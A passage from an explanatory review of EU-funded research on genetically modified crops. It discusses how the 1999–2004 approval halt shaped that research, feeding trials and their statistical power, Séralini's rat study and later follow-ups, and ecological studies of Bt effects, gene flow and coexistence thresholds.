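| Main aim | Environment | Food safety | Biomaterials and biofuels | Policy and communication | Total |
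|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for a possible harm | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Designing methods of safety assessment | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Developing plants, microbes, or breeding and containment techniques | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Detection, traceability and coexistence | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Communication, regulation and public opinion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 21 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 50 |

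In the largest group of projects, researchers tried to make something. In the environment chapter, NONEMA's researchers worked on potatoes that resist parasitic worms, and SUSTAIN's on wheat that needs less nitrogen fertiliser. These crops are presumably in the chapter because they might benefit the environment. AENEAS, a project on how maize passes on its responses to stress, started only in 2009 and had no findings to report. The biomaterials chapter includes work on rubber plants, poplars for energy and vaccines grown in plants.

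Some of these classifications are debatable. EURICE's researchers developed rice that resists a fungus, but they also measured gene flow to weedy rice. RHIZOREMEDIATION's researchers engineered bacteria to break down pollutants in soil and checked what happened to the other bacteria there. A generous count would add these two projects, SIGMEA and all seven projects on assessment methods to the 13 in the first row, for a total of 23, which is still fewer than half of the projects.

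Maive Rute, the Commission's director for biotechnologies, agriculture and food, wrote in her foreword that the money had gone into coexistence techniques, detection tools and methods for risk assessment. Regulators need all of these, but a test that detects GM soybeans in a biscuit doesn't show whether the soybeans are safe.

The 13 projects that did test for harm also varied in subject. Of the 11 in the environment chapter, five studied Bt maize or Bt cotton, which farmers were already growing. One of these, PROBENBT, mainly examined whether insects would become resistant to Bt maize, which would make the crop less useful. Five others used experimental plants or bacteria, including grapevines that resist a virus and bacteria that stimulate root growth. The last, ANGEL, used ordinary lettuce and chicory to learn how far genes from a future GM crop might spread.

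The headline claim therefore rests on far fewer tests than "more than 130 projects" suggests. If researchers did not look for harm, the lack of reported harm is not evidence of safety. The projects that did look provide better evidence, but for particular combinations of gene, crop and species. Results on Bt maize and soil animals, for example, are of little use in judging a different trait in a different crop.

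### Planned before the halt, or after it?

The Commission's programme began at least 13 years before the halt, so the halt did not create it. Some of the later projects also built on earlier work. NONEMA continued work from previous programmes, and the virus-resistant vines and plums in the TRANSVIR project had been planted in 1996.

Even so, most of the environmental research in the 2010 review began after the ministers' declarations of June 1999. The first of the 21 projects started in February 2000. Eighteen started during the halt, SIGMEA started in May 2004, the month the halt ended, and two started later. The two earliest, NONEMA and EURICE, have contract numbers from 1999, so their applicants may have planned them before the ministers met. The other 16 that started during the halt have contract numbers from 2000 to 2002.

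The halt may not have caused the spending. Nearly all of these projects belonged to the fifth Framework Programme (FP5), one of the Commission's multi-year programmes for funding research of all kinds, and it would have funded some biotechnology anyway. But the political dispute influenced what researchers proposed. The team behind BT-BIONOTA, which studied how Bt crops affect insects other than pests, cited growing public and political concern about such effects as a reason for the work.

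Most of the results came too late to affect the end of the halt. Of the 11 environmental projects that tested for harm, three had finished when the Commission approved Bt11 sweet corn in May 2004. The other eight finished between December 2004 and June 2006. The earliest of the 11 began in October 2000, 16 months after the declarations, and each lasted 36 to 52 months. Governments would have had to extend the halt by about two years to wait for all the results.

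### What the halt did to research

Field experiments stayed legal during the halt, but their number fell steeply. The project summaries show several reasons why planned experiments failed or never took place.

Some scientists could not get permission for open releases, or believed they could not. In ECOSAFE, a project on bacteria that help plants take up nitrogen, researchers tested the natural strains in fields but kept the GM strains in contained trials. They said this was because of an EU moratorium on approving open releases. They were wrong about the law, but their explanation suggests that the halt on sales discouraged research it did not formally cover. In POTATOCONTROL, researchers wanted to protect potatoes with a disabled strain of a bacterium that causes rot, but national authorities refused to issue permits to release it.

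Some projects also lost field trials to vandalism. Activists vandalised POTATOCONTROL's trial in the Netherlands, though the researchers saved part of it. In July 2004 vandals destroyed SUSTAIN's GM wheat trials in Spain, so the team could not establish how the wheat performed in the field. The team said it was the first such attack in Spain. It came two months after the halt ended, so it is hard to blame on the halt. In Britain, according to CORDIS, the High Court ruled in October 2001 that public-order law did not apply to people who destroyed GM crops when nobody else was in the field to feel intimidated.

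Other teams still ran field trials. BT-BIONOTA's researchers tested Bt aubergine, potato, oilseed rape and maize over two or three seasons each, and ECOGEN's grew GM maize in Denmark and France. SIGMEA's researchers surveyed Spanish farmers about how Bt maize had performed in the 2002 to 2004 seasons. Yield gains ranged from zero to 11.8%, depending on the province and the number of pests. The researchers could study this maize in commercial use because the EU had approved it before the halt, but they could not do the same for crops still awaiting approval.

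Many European consumers did not want GM food, which gave companies another reason to give up field trials, since a company will not pay to test a crop it cannot sell. The fall in field trials therefore cannot be attributed to the halt alone.

If the halt was the main cause of the decline, research should have recovered once it ended, whereas a lasting decline would suggest weak demand. But the end of the halt in 2004 doesn't show which mattered more, because approvals for growing GM crops in Europe barely resumed and companies still faced both obstacles. Researchers in the TRANSCONTAINER project (2006–2009) noted that EU regulation had so far allowed only one GM crop on European fields.

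Farmers were more willing than consumers to accept GM crops. In a SIGMEA survey in six countries, 41% of farmers said they were prepared to plant herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape or maize, or maize with both herbicide tolerance and Bt insect resistance, though their willingness depended heavily on the coexistence rules. ECOGEN's economists estimated that maize farmers lost about €150 million a year because the EU had postponed the full introduction of Bt maize. The gain per citizen would have been very small, which they thought might help explain consumers' reluctance. The economists called the decision to wait for labelling and coexistence rules wise but expensive, and considered further delay unjustified.

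Publicly funded projects give somewhat clearer evidence because they did not depend on sales. Lack of demand cannot explain why POTATOCONTROL's researchers failed to get a permit, or why ECOSAFE's kept their GM bacteria indoors. These cases show that caution among regulators and researchers prevented some experiments, but they are too few to show how many were prevented in total.

### Can the reviews be trusted?

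A sceptic has good reasons to question the reviews' independence. The European Commission promoted biotechnology as a source of growth while funding research on the risks, and Geoghegan-Quinn's introduction to the book praised its "enormous potential". In his introduction to the environment chapter, Marc Van Montagu, a plant geneticist at Ghent University, called GM technology undeniably important in the fight against poverty and hunger. He hoped robust data would "disarm the detractors of this powerful and invaluable technology". PROBENBT's full title begins "Protecting the benefits of Bt-toxins". Aventis CropScience, a developer of GM crops, was a partner in TRANSBAC, a project on whether genes could move from GM plants to bacteria.

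Van Montagu also made the best argument in defence of this research, which is that a scientist who proved GM crops harmful could expect recognition. Pusztai's experience shows that claiming harm can also damage a scientist's career, but the researchers in these projects did publish unwelcome results. Those who studied GM potatoes for the Andes confirmed that potato pollen fertilises wild relatives in the field, and advised planting only varieties that produce no pollen until someone had studied the consequences. POTATOCONTROL's researchers found serious drawbacks in all three methods they tested. By Van Montagu's count, the environmental projects produced about a hundred peer-reviewed papers, which other scientists could check.

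There is more reason to suspect bias in the general conclusion than in the projects. Dozens of teams in many countries produced the data, and they reported problems when they found them. But three authors drew the general conclusion, in a book whose introductions openly favoured the technology. They did not state their method, so readers cannot check how they got from the data to the conclusion.

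The other common criticism is that the studies were too short. Few of the environmental projects lasted more than four years. BT-BIONOTA's researchers acknowledged that their experiments might have missed small effects, or effects that appear only after several generations of insects. TRANSVIR is the main exception. Its researchers could follow plum trees for ten years, but only because the trees had been planted before the halt. They found no sign that the trees had given rise to new viruses.

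Van Montagu replied to such worries that 25 years of field trials had produced no evidence of harm. That is reassuring about large, obvious effects, but much less so about effects nobody measured. Longer studies could rule out smaller effects than a three-year project can, though they could not prove complete safety either.

The Commission's researchers and officials did act on the general conclusion in one respect. Economidis and his co-authors wrote that projects under the seventh Framework Programme now examined biotechnology's potential benefits as well as its risks, because of the growing evidence that it was no riskier than the alternatives.

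## Feeding trials and other tests of GM food

In nine of the ten food-safety projects in the European Commission's 2010 review, researchers developed ways to test or detect GM food. Europe needed these methods because the EU's Scientific Committee on Food had suggested animal studies for some novel foods in 1997 without explaining how to do them. Pusztai's experiment then showed that a poor design could leave the results open to dispute. Five of the ten projects started in February or March 2000, but the main animal results appeared in journals only in 2007, almost three years after the halt ended.

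### Comparing a GM food with its closest relative

Toxicologists usually test a chemical by giving animals far more of it than any person would consume. They can't do this with a whole food, because an animal that eats almost nothing but potatoes will fall ill from the unbalanced diet. Regulators therefore compare a GM food with its closest conventional counterpart. They assume the conventional food is acceptable because people have eaten it safely for a long time, and they investigate any differences in the GM version.

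This approach is called substantial equivalence. According to Sesikeran and Vasanthi, of India's National Institute of Nutrition, a GM food may match its counterpart, match it except for the new trait, or differ more widely. Most GM crops on the market when they wrote, in 2007, were of the second kind, so testing concentrated on the new protein.

ENTRANSFOOD, a network that included universities, biotechnology companies, food retailers, regulators and consumer groups, turned the idea into a four-step procedure. Assessors first describe the parent crop, including any natural toxins. They then examine the inserted DNA, test whether the new proteins are toxic or could cause allergies, and finally assess the whole food. If the level of a nutrient or toxin falls outside the crop's natural range, they investigate further, using animal tests if necessary. Harry Kuiper, the food-safety scientist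 who coordinated the network, wrote that EFSA later built this approach into its own strategy.

The second step depends on accurate information from the companies. Researchers in QPCRGMOFOOD, a project on detection methods, asked companies for the DNA sequences around the inserted genes, mostly without success. They then worked out the sequences of 11 GM lines themselves, including Bt11 and MON 810. For about half of the lines, their results conflicted with the companies' official dossiers. Regulators had been relying on incorrect descriptions of what was in these crops, though that doesn't show that any of them was harmful.

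### Unintended changes

Comparing composition reveals a change only if somebody measures the substance that changed. GMOCARE's researchers tried to solve this problem with profiling, which measures the activity of thousands of genes, or the levels of many proteins or small molecules, without selecting them in advance. They studied more than 135 GM lines, including potatoes, tomatoes and thale cress, a small weed that geneticists use as a model plant.

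Some of their control plants had received inserted DNA without the gene for the new trait. Others had only gone through tissue culture, in which scientists regrow whole plants from cells. Both kinds also differed from ordinary plants in composition, so a difference between a GM potato and its parent may not come from the new gene. This is one reason the Royal Society's reviewers had wanted Pusztai to test several strains.

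The conventional analysis of selected substances found no unexpected changes linked to any particular new gene. Profiling was more sensitive. In GM tomatoes, changing one chemical pathway also affected pathways that had seemed unrelated, and some unintended effects appeared to be heritable. But it was hard to tell whether such differences mattered. In thale cress, for example, the genes that stood out all respond to stress, and their activity varied enormously even between plants in nearly identical conditions. GMOCARE's researchers concluded that scientists needed to know much more about natural variation before regulators could require profiling.

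The same difficulty affects later work by critics of GM crops. *An integrated multi-omics analysis of the NK603 Roundup-tolerant GM maize* compared the proteins and small molecules in a herbicide-tolerant maize with those in a close non-GM relative, and attributed metabolic disturbances to the process of genetic modification. But a comparison with one relative doesn't show how much ordinary maize varieties differ from one another, and a difference in composition isn't necessarily harmful.

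Unlike most of the Commission's projects, EXPRESS FINGERPRINTS compared genetic engineering with an older technique. Its researchers altered *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium used to make cheese, both by genetic engineering and by chemical mutagenesis, which EU law regulates differently. Gene activity and protein levels changed at least as much in the chemical mutants as in the engineered ones. Natural strains also differed more from one another than the altered strains did from their parents. This supports the Commission's claim that GMOs are not inherently riskier, but the evidence comes from three sets of bacterial strains with fairly simple changes, and gene activity is at most an indirect sign of harm.

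### Gene transfer to gut bacteria

Developers have often inserted an antibiotic-resistance gene alongside the gene they want, to help them pick out the plant cells that have taken up the new DNA. If a gut bacterium acquired the resistance gene from food, the antibiotic might no longer work against it. The movement of a gene to an unrelated organism without reproduction is called horizontal gene transfer, and GMOBILITY's researchers tried to estimate how often it would happen.

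The researchers first followed DNA through the gut. It was still detectable in stomach material after an hour, but in the small intestine of rats and pigs it soon broke down to undetectable levels. In the caecum of rats, where the large intestine begins, it stayed remarkably intact.

The researchers then made bacteria with a damaged copy of *nptII*, a resistance gene used in GM plants. A bacterium that takes up an intact copy can repair its own and become resistant. They chose this design to make transfer more likely, because matching DNA helps the bacterium insert the new piece into its own DNA. The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* never became resistant when exposed to DNA from GM potatoes. *Streptococcus gordonii*, which lives in the mouth, took up DNA much more readily. The researchers calculated that, in conditions like those in the mouth, 3.2 in a billion of these bacteria would become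 resistant through contact with unprocessed GM potato, and one in 10¹⁷ through contact with processed potato.

The rate of 3.2 in a billion, which would not be negligible in a mouth containing billions of bacteria, applies only to bacteria that already have a closely matching gene. For the rest, the researchers suggested multiplying it by 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, which gives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, or one bacterium in 200 million billion. These figures are extrapolations from laboratory conditions. The researchers detected no transfer to *Streptococcus* in the colon or in the first stomach of ruminants.

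A very rare transfer could still matter if the patient then took the antibiotic, which would kill the competing bacteria and let the resistant one multiply. ENTRANSFOOD's members therefore also ranked the resistance genes by how common each already was in the environment and how much doctors needed the antibiotic. They concluded that *nptII* and another gene, *hpt*, added no risk, and recommended caution with others.

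### A rice that was meant to be toxic

Pusztai had tried to separate the effect of a new protein from the effects of inserting its gene. SAFOTEST's researchers set out to do this properly, with three kinds of GM rice. One contained GNA, the snowdrop lectin from Pusztai's potatoes, and another contained a Bt protein. The third contained PHA-E, a kidney bean lectin that is highly toxic to mammals. The researchers included it to check that their method could detect a known poison.

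*New methods for the safety testing of transgenic food*, by Knudsen, Poulsen and Kledal, describes a plan to use a semisynthetic diet whose ingredients the researchers could exchange to correct for known nutritional differences between the GM rice and its parent. Pusztai's critics said he had not adequately corrected for such differences. The researchers exposed human and rat gut cells to all three proteins, according to CORDIS's *Construction of cDNA microarrays and evaluation of data obtained*. A 28-day rat study then helped them choose measurements sensitive to lectins.

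In the main study of the toxic rice, rats ate a diet of 60% rice for 90 days. One group ate the conventional parent rice. A second ate the PHA-E rice, which supplied about 30 milligrams of lectin per kilogram of body weight a day. A third ate the PHA-E rice plus another 70 milligrams of purified lectin. Any effect of the lectin should be stronger in the third group, while a side effect of inserting the gene should be about the same in both GM groups.

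Poulsen, Schrøder and colleagues (2007), in *Safety testing of GM-rice expressing PHA-E lectin using a new animal test design*, detected the effects of the lectin in the rice. Rats fed PHA-E also had heavier lymph nodes around the gut, according to the review *Insecticidal Activity of Plant Lectins and Potential Application in Crop Protection*. GENERA, an online database of studies on GM crops, therefore records a "negative effect" on safety for the paper. A simple count of studies for and against GM food would include this paper as evidence against, even though scientists had made the rice toxic on purpose.

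The other two rices caused no apparent harm. *A 90-day safety study in Wistar rats fed genetically modified rice expressing snowdrop lectin* (Poulsen, Kroghsbo and colleagues) describes the test of the GNA rice, for which the same review reports no adverse effects. *A 90-day safety study of genetically modified rice expressing Cry1Ab protein* (Schrøder, Poulsen and colleagues, 2007) gives the rats' daily dose of Bt protein as 0.54 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The rice contained 15 milligrams of the protein per kilogram, so the rats ate 36 grams of rice per kilogram of body weight each day. A 70-kilogram person would have to eat 2.5 kilograms of dry rice a day to match that. This margin is comfortable but much smaller than toxicologists can achieve with a pure chemical.

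A later project, NOFORISK, showed why researchers can't simply raise the dose. Researchers fed hamsters diets with up to 60% GM or ordinary potato for 90 days. Animals on 40% or 60% potato differed from those on less, but it made no difference whether the potatoes were GM.

SAFOTEST's researchers considered the 90-day study sensitive enough to show whether a GM food had harmful effects at the dose tested. Their test of toxic rice gives this only limited support, because it showed that the method can detect a strong poison when researchers know what to look for, but not how weak an effect it can detect. The Bt rice study also lacked a group fed extra purified protein, and Schrøder and colleagues concluded that such groups are needed to assess unintended effects.

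### The smallest effect a trial can detect

Suppose that researchers compare a GM group with a control group of the same size, n, on a measurement such as liver weight. They usually want 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. These requirements correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 on the scale of the normal distribution, which add up to 2.8. If individual rats vary by one standard deviation, the difference between two group averages varies by √(2/n) standard deviations. The smallest difference that the trial can reliably detect is therefore:

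smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

With ten rats per group, the smallest difference a feeding trial can reliably detect is 1.25 standard deviations. If livers weighed 10 grams on average with a standard deviation of 1 gram, the food would have to change the average by about 1.25 grams for the trial to reliably detect the effect.

The calculation is different for diseases, because each rat either has the disease or does not. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n rats is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so researchers who see no cases can be reasonably confident only that the risk is below about 3/n. The approximation is slightly too high for small groups (for ten rats it gives 30%, and the exact limit is 26%).

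| Rats per group | Smallest detectable difference (standard deviations) | Upper limit on risk after zero cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 30% |
| 16 | 0.99 | 19% |
| 20 | 0.89 | 15% |
| 50 | 0.56 | 6% |

To detect a difference of half a standard deviation between groups, researchers would need 63 rats per group. To show that a disease affects fewer than one rat in a thousand, they would need 3,000 rats without a single case. Real trials often need more, because results from rats that share a cage are not fully independent and many diseases also occur in untreated rats.

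### Séralini's two-year study

In September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini, a biologist at the University of Caen, and his colleagues published a two-year rat study of NK603, a Monsanto maize that tolerates the glyphosate herbicide Roundup. They reported liver and kidney damage, more tumours and earlier deaths among rats that had eaten the maize or drunk water containing Roundup. The journal, *Food and Chemical Toxicology*, retracted the paper in November 2013. The editor found no fraud but considered the results inconclusive because the groups were small and this strain of rat often develops tumours anyway. Another journal republished the study in 2014.

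Séralini had already reanalysed Monsanto's 90-day study of a different maize, MON 863, and claimed to see signs of liver and kidney damage. *Report of an Expert Panel* (2007) rejected his reading.

The two-year study used 200 rats in ten groups of ten males and ten females, as his team explains in *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment*. Three groups ate NK603 that farmers had sprayed with Roundup, three ate unsprayed NK603, three drank Roundup in their water, and one served as the control for the other nine.

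This is a serious problem if tumours are common. Suppose half of all rats develop one whatever they eat. A control group of ten would then have three or fewer cases about 17% of the time by chance, and all nine treated groups would tend to look less healthy in comparison. The nine comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same ten control rats of each sex.

In *Republished study*, Séralini's team defended their group size. They had modelled their study on Monsanto's to make the results comparable, and they saw no reason to follow the standard cancer protocol, with 50 rats per group, because earlier reviews had indicated no specific cancer risk. This is a reasonable defence of the blood and urine tests, but not of conclusions about tumours. The comparison with Monsanto is fair, though, because the company had taken blood from only ten rats per group, and if ten rats are too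 few to establish harm, they are also too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Later work on the same animals weakened the case against the maize. In *Transcriptome and metabolome analysis of liver and kidneys of rats*, Mesnage, Arno and colleagues (2017), including Séralini, could not distinguish the rats fed NK603 from the controls by their gene activity. They estimated that between 43% and 83% of the apparent differences were false positives.

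### GRACE, G-TwYST and GMO90+

Three publicly funded projects then provided larger or more careful trials. The EU-funded GRACE project had started in June 2012, a few months before Séralini's paper appeared. Its researchers tested the Bt maize MON 810 in four 90-day trials and one year-long trial. Rats ate diets with 11% or 33% GM maize, and the controls ate 33% non-GM maize. Monsanto had used the same two GM levels in its study, *Results of a 90-day safety assurance study with rats* (2006).

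*Variability of control data and relevance of observed group differences in five oral toxicity studies* reports group sizes of 16 rats of each sex in two of the 90-day trials, 10 in the other two and 20 in the one-year trial. A group of 16 is enough to detect a difference of about one standard deviation. Repeating the trials was as useful as using larger groups, because researchers could check whether a significant difference in one trial recurred in the others.

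*Ninety-day oral toxicity studies on two genetically modified maize MON810 varieties* (Zeljenková, Ambrušová et al., 2014) and *One-year oral toxicity study on a genetically modified maize MON810 variety* (Zeljenková, Aláčová et al., 2016) reported no adverse effects. Testbiotech, a German group critical of GM crops, objected to how the researchers had presented and interpreted the ninety-day results. *Response to a report and press release by Bauer-Panskus and Then* (Steinberg, 2014) answered its criticisms point by point.

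Researchers also measured gene activity, which was not one of the standard measurements. *Transcriptomic Analysis of Intestinal Tissues from Two 90-Day Feeding Studies in Rats* (Sharbati, Bohmer and colleagues, 2017) examined it in the gut. *Expression profiling of key pathways in rat liver after a one-year feeding trial* reported that the activity of some stress-response genes had changed in males from the one-year trial, but females showed no matching response and the researchers could not attribute the change to the inserted gene.

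G-TwYST, another EU project, dealt with Séralini's claims more directly. *Facilitating a transparent and tailored scientific discussion about the added value of animal feeding trials* describes the project's commitment, when it began in April 2014, to publish its plans and results openly. Its researchers fed rats NK603 maize in two 90-day trials, one with up to 50% GM maize in the diet, and in a two-year trial with 11% and 33%. Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies*, found no adverse effects of the maize, whether or not farmers had sprayed it with Roundup. They did not repeat Séralini's study exactly, because they used a different strain of rat, but a poison strong enough to cause the damage he reported should have affected their rats too.

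In France, researchers in the publicly funded GMO90+ project fed MON 810 and NK603 to rats for six months and also found no biologically meaningful effects.

The combined results make it unlikely that either maize, at up to a third of the diet, causes large changes in most rats' organs or blood. They apply to two maizes with well-known traits and are only indirect evidence about a GM crop that contains a different protein.

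### Rare, slow and allergic effects

EFSA's *Assessment of genetically modified maize 1507 × MIR162 × MON810 × NK603* describes a 90-day study of MON 810 in which one female rat developed breast cancer. The EU made this type of study compulsory in 2013. EFSA judged the tumour incidental, which is plausible because rats develop such tumours spontaneously, but one case in a small group could not show whether the food had a rare effect. If all 450 million people in the EU ate a food that made one person in 10,000 ill, 45,000 people would become ill. Researchers would need to test 30,000 rats without finding a case to rule out a risk of that size in rats.

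A 90-day trial is weak evidence about cancer or any other disease that takes most of a lifetime to develop, and no SAFOTEST trial lasted longer than that. The longest MON 810 trial discussed here lasted one year. Duration is less of a problem for NK603, which was tested for two years, most of a rat's life.

Allergies are even harder to test for, because they depend on each person's immune system, and ordinary rats predict them poorly. Kroghsbo, Madsen and colleagues found in *Immunotoxicological studies of genetically modified rice expressing PHA-E lectin or Bt toxin* (2008) that SAFOTEST's rats produced antibodies against both PHA-E and the Bt protein. This shows that the rats' immune systems had reacted to the proteins, but not that the rats were allergic to them. The researchers also warned that rats in future trials should be kept from inhaling proteins from other groups' food, which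 could blur the comparison. In GRACE, Tulinská, Adel-Patient and colleagues studied the immune system separately in *Humoral and cellular immune response in Wistar Han RCC rats* (2018).

The Commission tried to improve the evidence on allergies through the GMSAFOOD project, which ran from 2008 to 2011. Its researchers chose a GM pea because the bean protein that protects it from weevils could cause allergic reactions. They planned to feed the pea to mice, rats, pigs and salmon, some of them during pregnancy or growth, and to mice with transplanted human immune systems. They aimed to find biomarkers, measurable signs in the body that would reveal a harmful reaction after a food had gone on sale. The project had no results to report when the Commission published its review in 2010.

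Kuiper thought that monitoring after sale could complement safety assessment before approval but not replace it. Monitoring can cover millions of people, which no feeding trial can. But it can begin only once people are eating the food, so a halt on approvals delays the evidence that would be most useful for detecting rare allergies.

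## Ecological studies: insects, soil and gene flow

European researchers closely studied three of the ways GM crops might harm the countryside. A Bt crop might poison insects and soil animals other than the pests it targets. Inserted genes might spread to other fields and to wild plants. Pests might also evolve resistance to Bt, which would deprive farmers of a useful tool. In most experiments, researchers saw no harm to other insects or to soil life. Gene flow and resistance certainly do happen, so research on them was mainly about how to limit them.

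### Predators on Bt crops

Monarch caterpillars swallow Bt pollen directly, but a predator such as a lacewing larva can take in the toxin by eating a caterpillar that has fed on Bt maize. BT-BIONOTA's researchers studied this food chain because lacewings help farmers by eating pests. The prey was the cotton leafworm, a caterpillar that grows slowly on Bt maize and often dies.

According to the European Commission's 2010 review, high, continuous doses of pure toxin could harm lacewing larvae, but larvae that ate leafworms took in only about 1% of the harmful concentration. Lacewings still did worse when they ate leafworms raised on Bt maize. The researchers thought this was most likely because sick caterpillars are poor food, though they admitted this was hard to prove.

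If so, the toxin isn't poisoning the lacewings, but the crop may still be bad for them, depending largely on whether they can find other prey. In field cages of Bt aubergines, the larvae developed more slowly even with a natural mixture of prey. Parasitic wasps, which lay their eggs in or on other insects, showed no adverse effects from Bt maize, oilseed rape or aubergine in the combinations listed in the review. For pollinators, the researchers saw signs of changed behaviour and recommended further study.

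The field trials covered three seasons of aubergine, two of potato, two of oilseed rape and three of maize. In nine of these ten crop-seasons, the overall diversity of insects, spiders and their relatives was about the same in Bt and ordinary plots. In the third maize season, it was lower in the Bt plots. If Bt made no difference, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten separate tests would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, so chance is a plausible explanation. But an effect that builds up slowly would also appear in the last season, and the project had no fourth maize season to check.

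### Soil life compared with ploughing and pesticides

Bt maize leaves toxin in the soil, where earthworms and smaller animals break down dead plants. ECOGEN's researchers looked for harm in laboratory tests on single species, in greenhouse containers with several species, and in fields in Denmark, northern France and southern France over four years.

In the laboratory, neither pure toxin nor Bt maize harmed the mites, worms, springtails, snails and microscopic animals tested. Some insecticides that farmers used at the field sites did harm soil invertebrates. In the greenhouse, soil type and the plants' growth stage made the biggest difference, and the GM variety had less effect than pesticides.

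In the fields, the researchers counted organisms from bacteria to earthworms. They also buried bags of straw to measure how fast it decayed, and Bt maize did not slow the decay at any site. For every major group of organisms, any difference between Bt and ordinary maize was no larger than the differences due to season, soil, ploughing or maize variety. Earthworm numbers, for example, fell dramatically where farmers skipped autumn ploughing but cultivated the surface vigorously in spring.

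Bt maize may still affect soil animals even if ploughing affects them more, and a farmer who switches to Bt maize may go on ploughing. Comparing Bt maize with insecticides is more useful, because it can replace them. In the survey of Spanish farmers in SIGMEA's *Sustainable Introduction of GM Crops into European Agriculture* (2007), growers of conventional maize sprayed insecticide an average of 0.86 times a year and growers of Bt maize 0.32 times, a difference of about one spraying every two years. This reduction benefits soil animals only on farms that would otherwise have sprayed.

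ECOGEN's researchers also built a computer model that ranked organic farming first, GM maize second and conventional maize last on combined ecological and economic criteria. Experts wrote the model's rules, so the ranking reflects their informed judgement rather than a measurement. The model grouped Bt and herbicide-tolerant maize together, although herbicide-tolerant maize had affected springtails and earthworms in the field. The researchers attributed these effects to the weedkiller. The British farm-scale evaluations examined the effects of weedkiller use on a much larger scale.

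### How far pollen and seed travel

Pollen from a GM crop can fertilise a neighbour's crop, leaving the inserted gene in some of the neighbour's grain. Seed can also travel on farm machinery, or drop to the ground at harvest and sprout in a later year as plants that farmers call volunteers.

The table combines SIGMEA's figures for maize and oilseed rape with ANGEL's for chicory and lettuce.

| Crop | Cross-pollination | Seed |
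|---|---|---|
| Maize | Falls 1,000-fold within 100 m; usually below 0.1% at 100 m | Few volunteers, mainly in southern Europe |
| Oilseed rape | Typically below 0.1% at 100 m, but sometimes still 0.1% between 100 m and 1 km | Survives for several years in the soil |
| Chicory | Highest within 20 m; below 1% at 60–90 m | Not reported |
| Lettuce | Usually no more than 5%, with higher values in one year | Mostly travels less than 10 m, but some travels over 100 m |

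Cross-pollination rates in maize and oilseed rape are similar over the first hundred metres. Farther away, the rate declines more slowly in oilseed rape, whose pollen is carried by insects as well as the wind. But fallen seed is a bigger problem than pollen. The plants that grow from it, called volunteers, can make up anything from less than 0.01% to more than 10% of a later oilseed rape harvest, depending on the soil, the weather and the farmer's methods. If a farmer grows GM oilseed rape and then returns to a conventional variety in the same field, distance from neighbouring fields won't keep GM volunteers out of the new crop. The farmer has to wait several years between the two crops, or delay cultivating the soil after harvest so that fallen seeds germinate and can be destroyed.

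Observations from five areas, covering more than 20 growing seasons, showed that oilseed rape growing wild along roadsides contributes little to the GM content of crops.

### The 0.9% threshold

EU rules require a label on a conventional product if more than 0.9% of it is unintended GM material. Estimates from the period suggested that conventional maize could stay below this limit if it grew about 25 metres from GM maize, but that the 0.1% limit favoured by organic organisations would require about 250 metres. For oilseed rape, they suggested that the 0.9% limit would require 100 to 200 metres between fields, and six to eight years between GM and conventional crops in the same field.

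SIGMEA's researchers simulated a landscape in Alsace where maize covered 70% of the arable land and a tenth of that maize was GM. Conventional maize fields contained an average of 0.23% GM material when the GM fields were scattered and 0.18% when they were grouped together. Both figures are well below the EU's 0.9% labelling threshold, but they cover only cross-pollination. If the seed that conventional farmers planted were 0.5% GM, the total in the scattered case would be about 0.73%.

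The margin also shrinks as more farmers adopt the crop. If cross-pollination rises roughly in proportion to the GM area, and 40% of the maize were GM, the average would be 4 × 0.23%, or 0.92%, with scattered fields and 0.72% with grouped ones. Grouping the GM fields could then keep an average harvest from needing a label.

Individual fields can exceed the limit even when the average does not. In Spain, where farmers grew Bt maize without special separation measures, some conventional fields surrounded by Bt maize exceeded 0.9%. However, cross-pollination is highest near the edge of a field, and the label depends on the whole harvest. If a conventional field stretches 200 metres away from a GM field and its far half contains 0.1% GM material, the near half can contain up to 1.7% before the average exceeds 0.9%. The farmer can also harvest the nearest strip separately and sell it as GM.

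SIGMEA's researchers preferred such local arrangements to the wide, uniform distances that most European countries had imposed. Under a uniform distance, a farmer whose field is too close to conventional maize has to plant conventional maize too, which can restrict the next farmer in turn. Harvesting a strip of the conventional field separately avoids this but depends on neighbours cooperating, and in some simulations the strip took up as much as 99% of the field. Another EU project, CO-EXTRA, studied how to keep GM and conventional products apart in the supply chain.

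### Wild plants and soil bacteria

Maize has no wild relatives in Europe, but many other crops do. ANGEL's researchers found plenty of evidence that ordinary cultivated chicory had passed genes to wild chicory. Hybrids kept breeding with wild plants and, in some conditions, survived at least as well as the wild plants did. Lettuce mostly fertilises itself, and evidence of gene flow into wild lettuce was scarce. Hybrids of cultivated and wild lettuce survived well at first but lost vigour over the generations. In the researchers' model, they could still displace wild lettuce in some circumstances.

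Companies produce sugar beet seed in parts of Italy and France, where wild beet pollinates the seed crop. Some of the seed then grows into weeds that flower in their first year. If the crop tolerates glyphosate, some of the weeds will too, and they can pass the tolerance gene to weed beet on neighbouring farms. Glyphosate would then work less well even for farmers who had never planted a GM crop. The weeds hardly affect the GM content of the harvest, because they produce little or no root.

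TRANSBAC's researchers examined horizontal gene transfer from plants to soil bacteria. They put new genes into chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis. Pollen rarely carries chloroplast DNA, so this should reduce gene flow to other plants. But bacteria might take up the new genes more easily, because a plant contains many copies of its chloroplast DNA and that DNA resembles bacterial DNA.

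About 98% of the inserted DNA broke down before it reached the soil, but traces remained there four years later. Inside infected plants, the researchers found 31 cases in which a bacterium had acquired the gene. This happened only in a strain to which they had added matching DNA, not in the same strain without it. Few natural soil bacteria had similar sequences, and the researchers did not estimate how often those might acquire the gene. They considered a definitive answer impossible. Researchers in the related CIMES project fed powdered Bt176 maize leaves to cockroaches for three years and found no sign that single-celled organisms in the insects' guts had taken up the new DNA.

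### Is gene flow a harm in itself?

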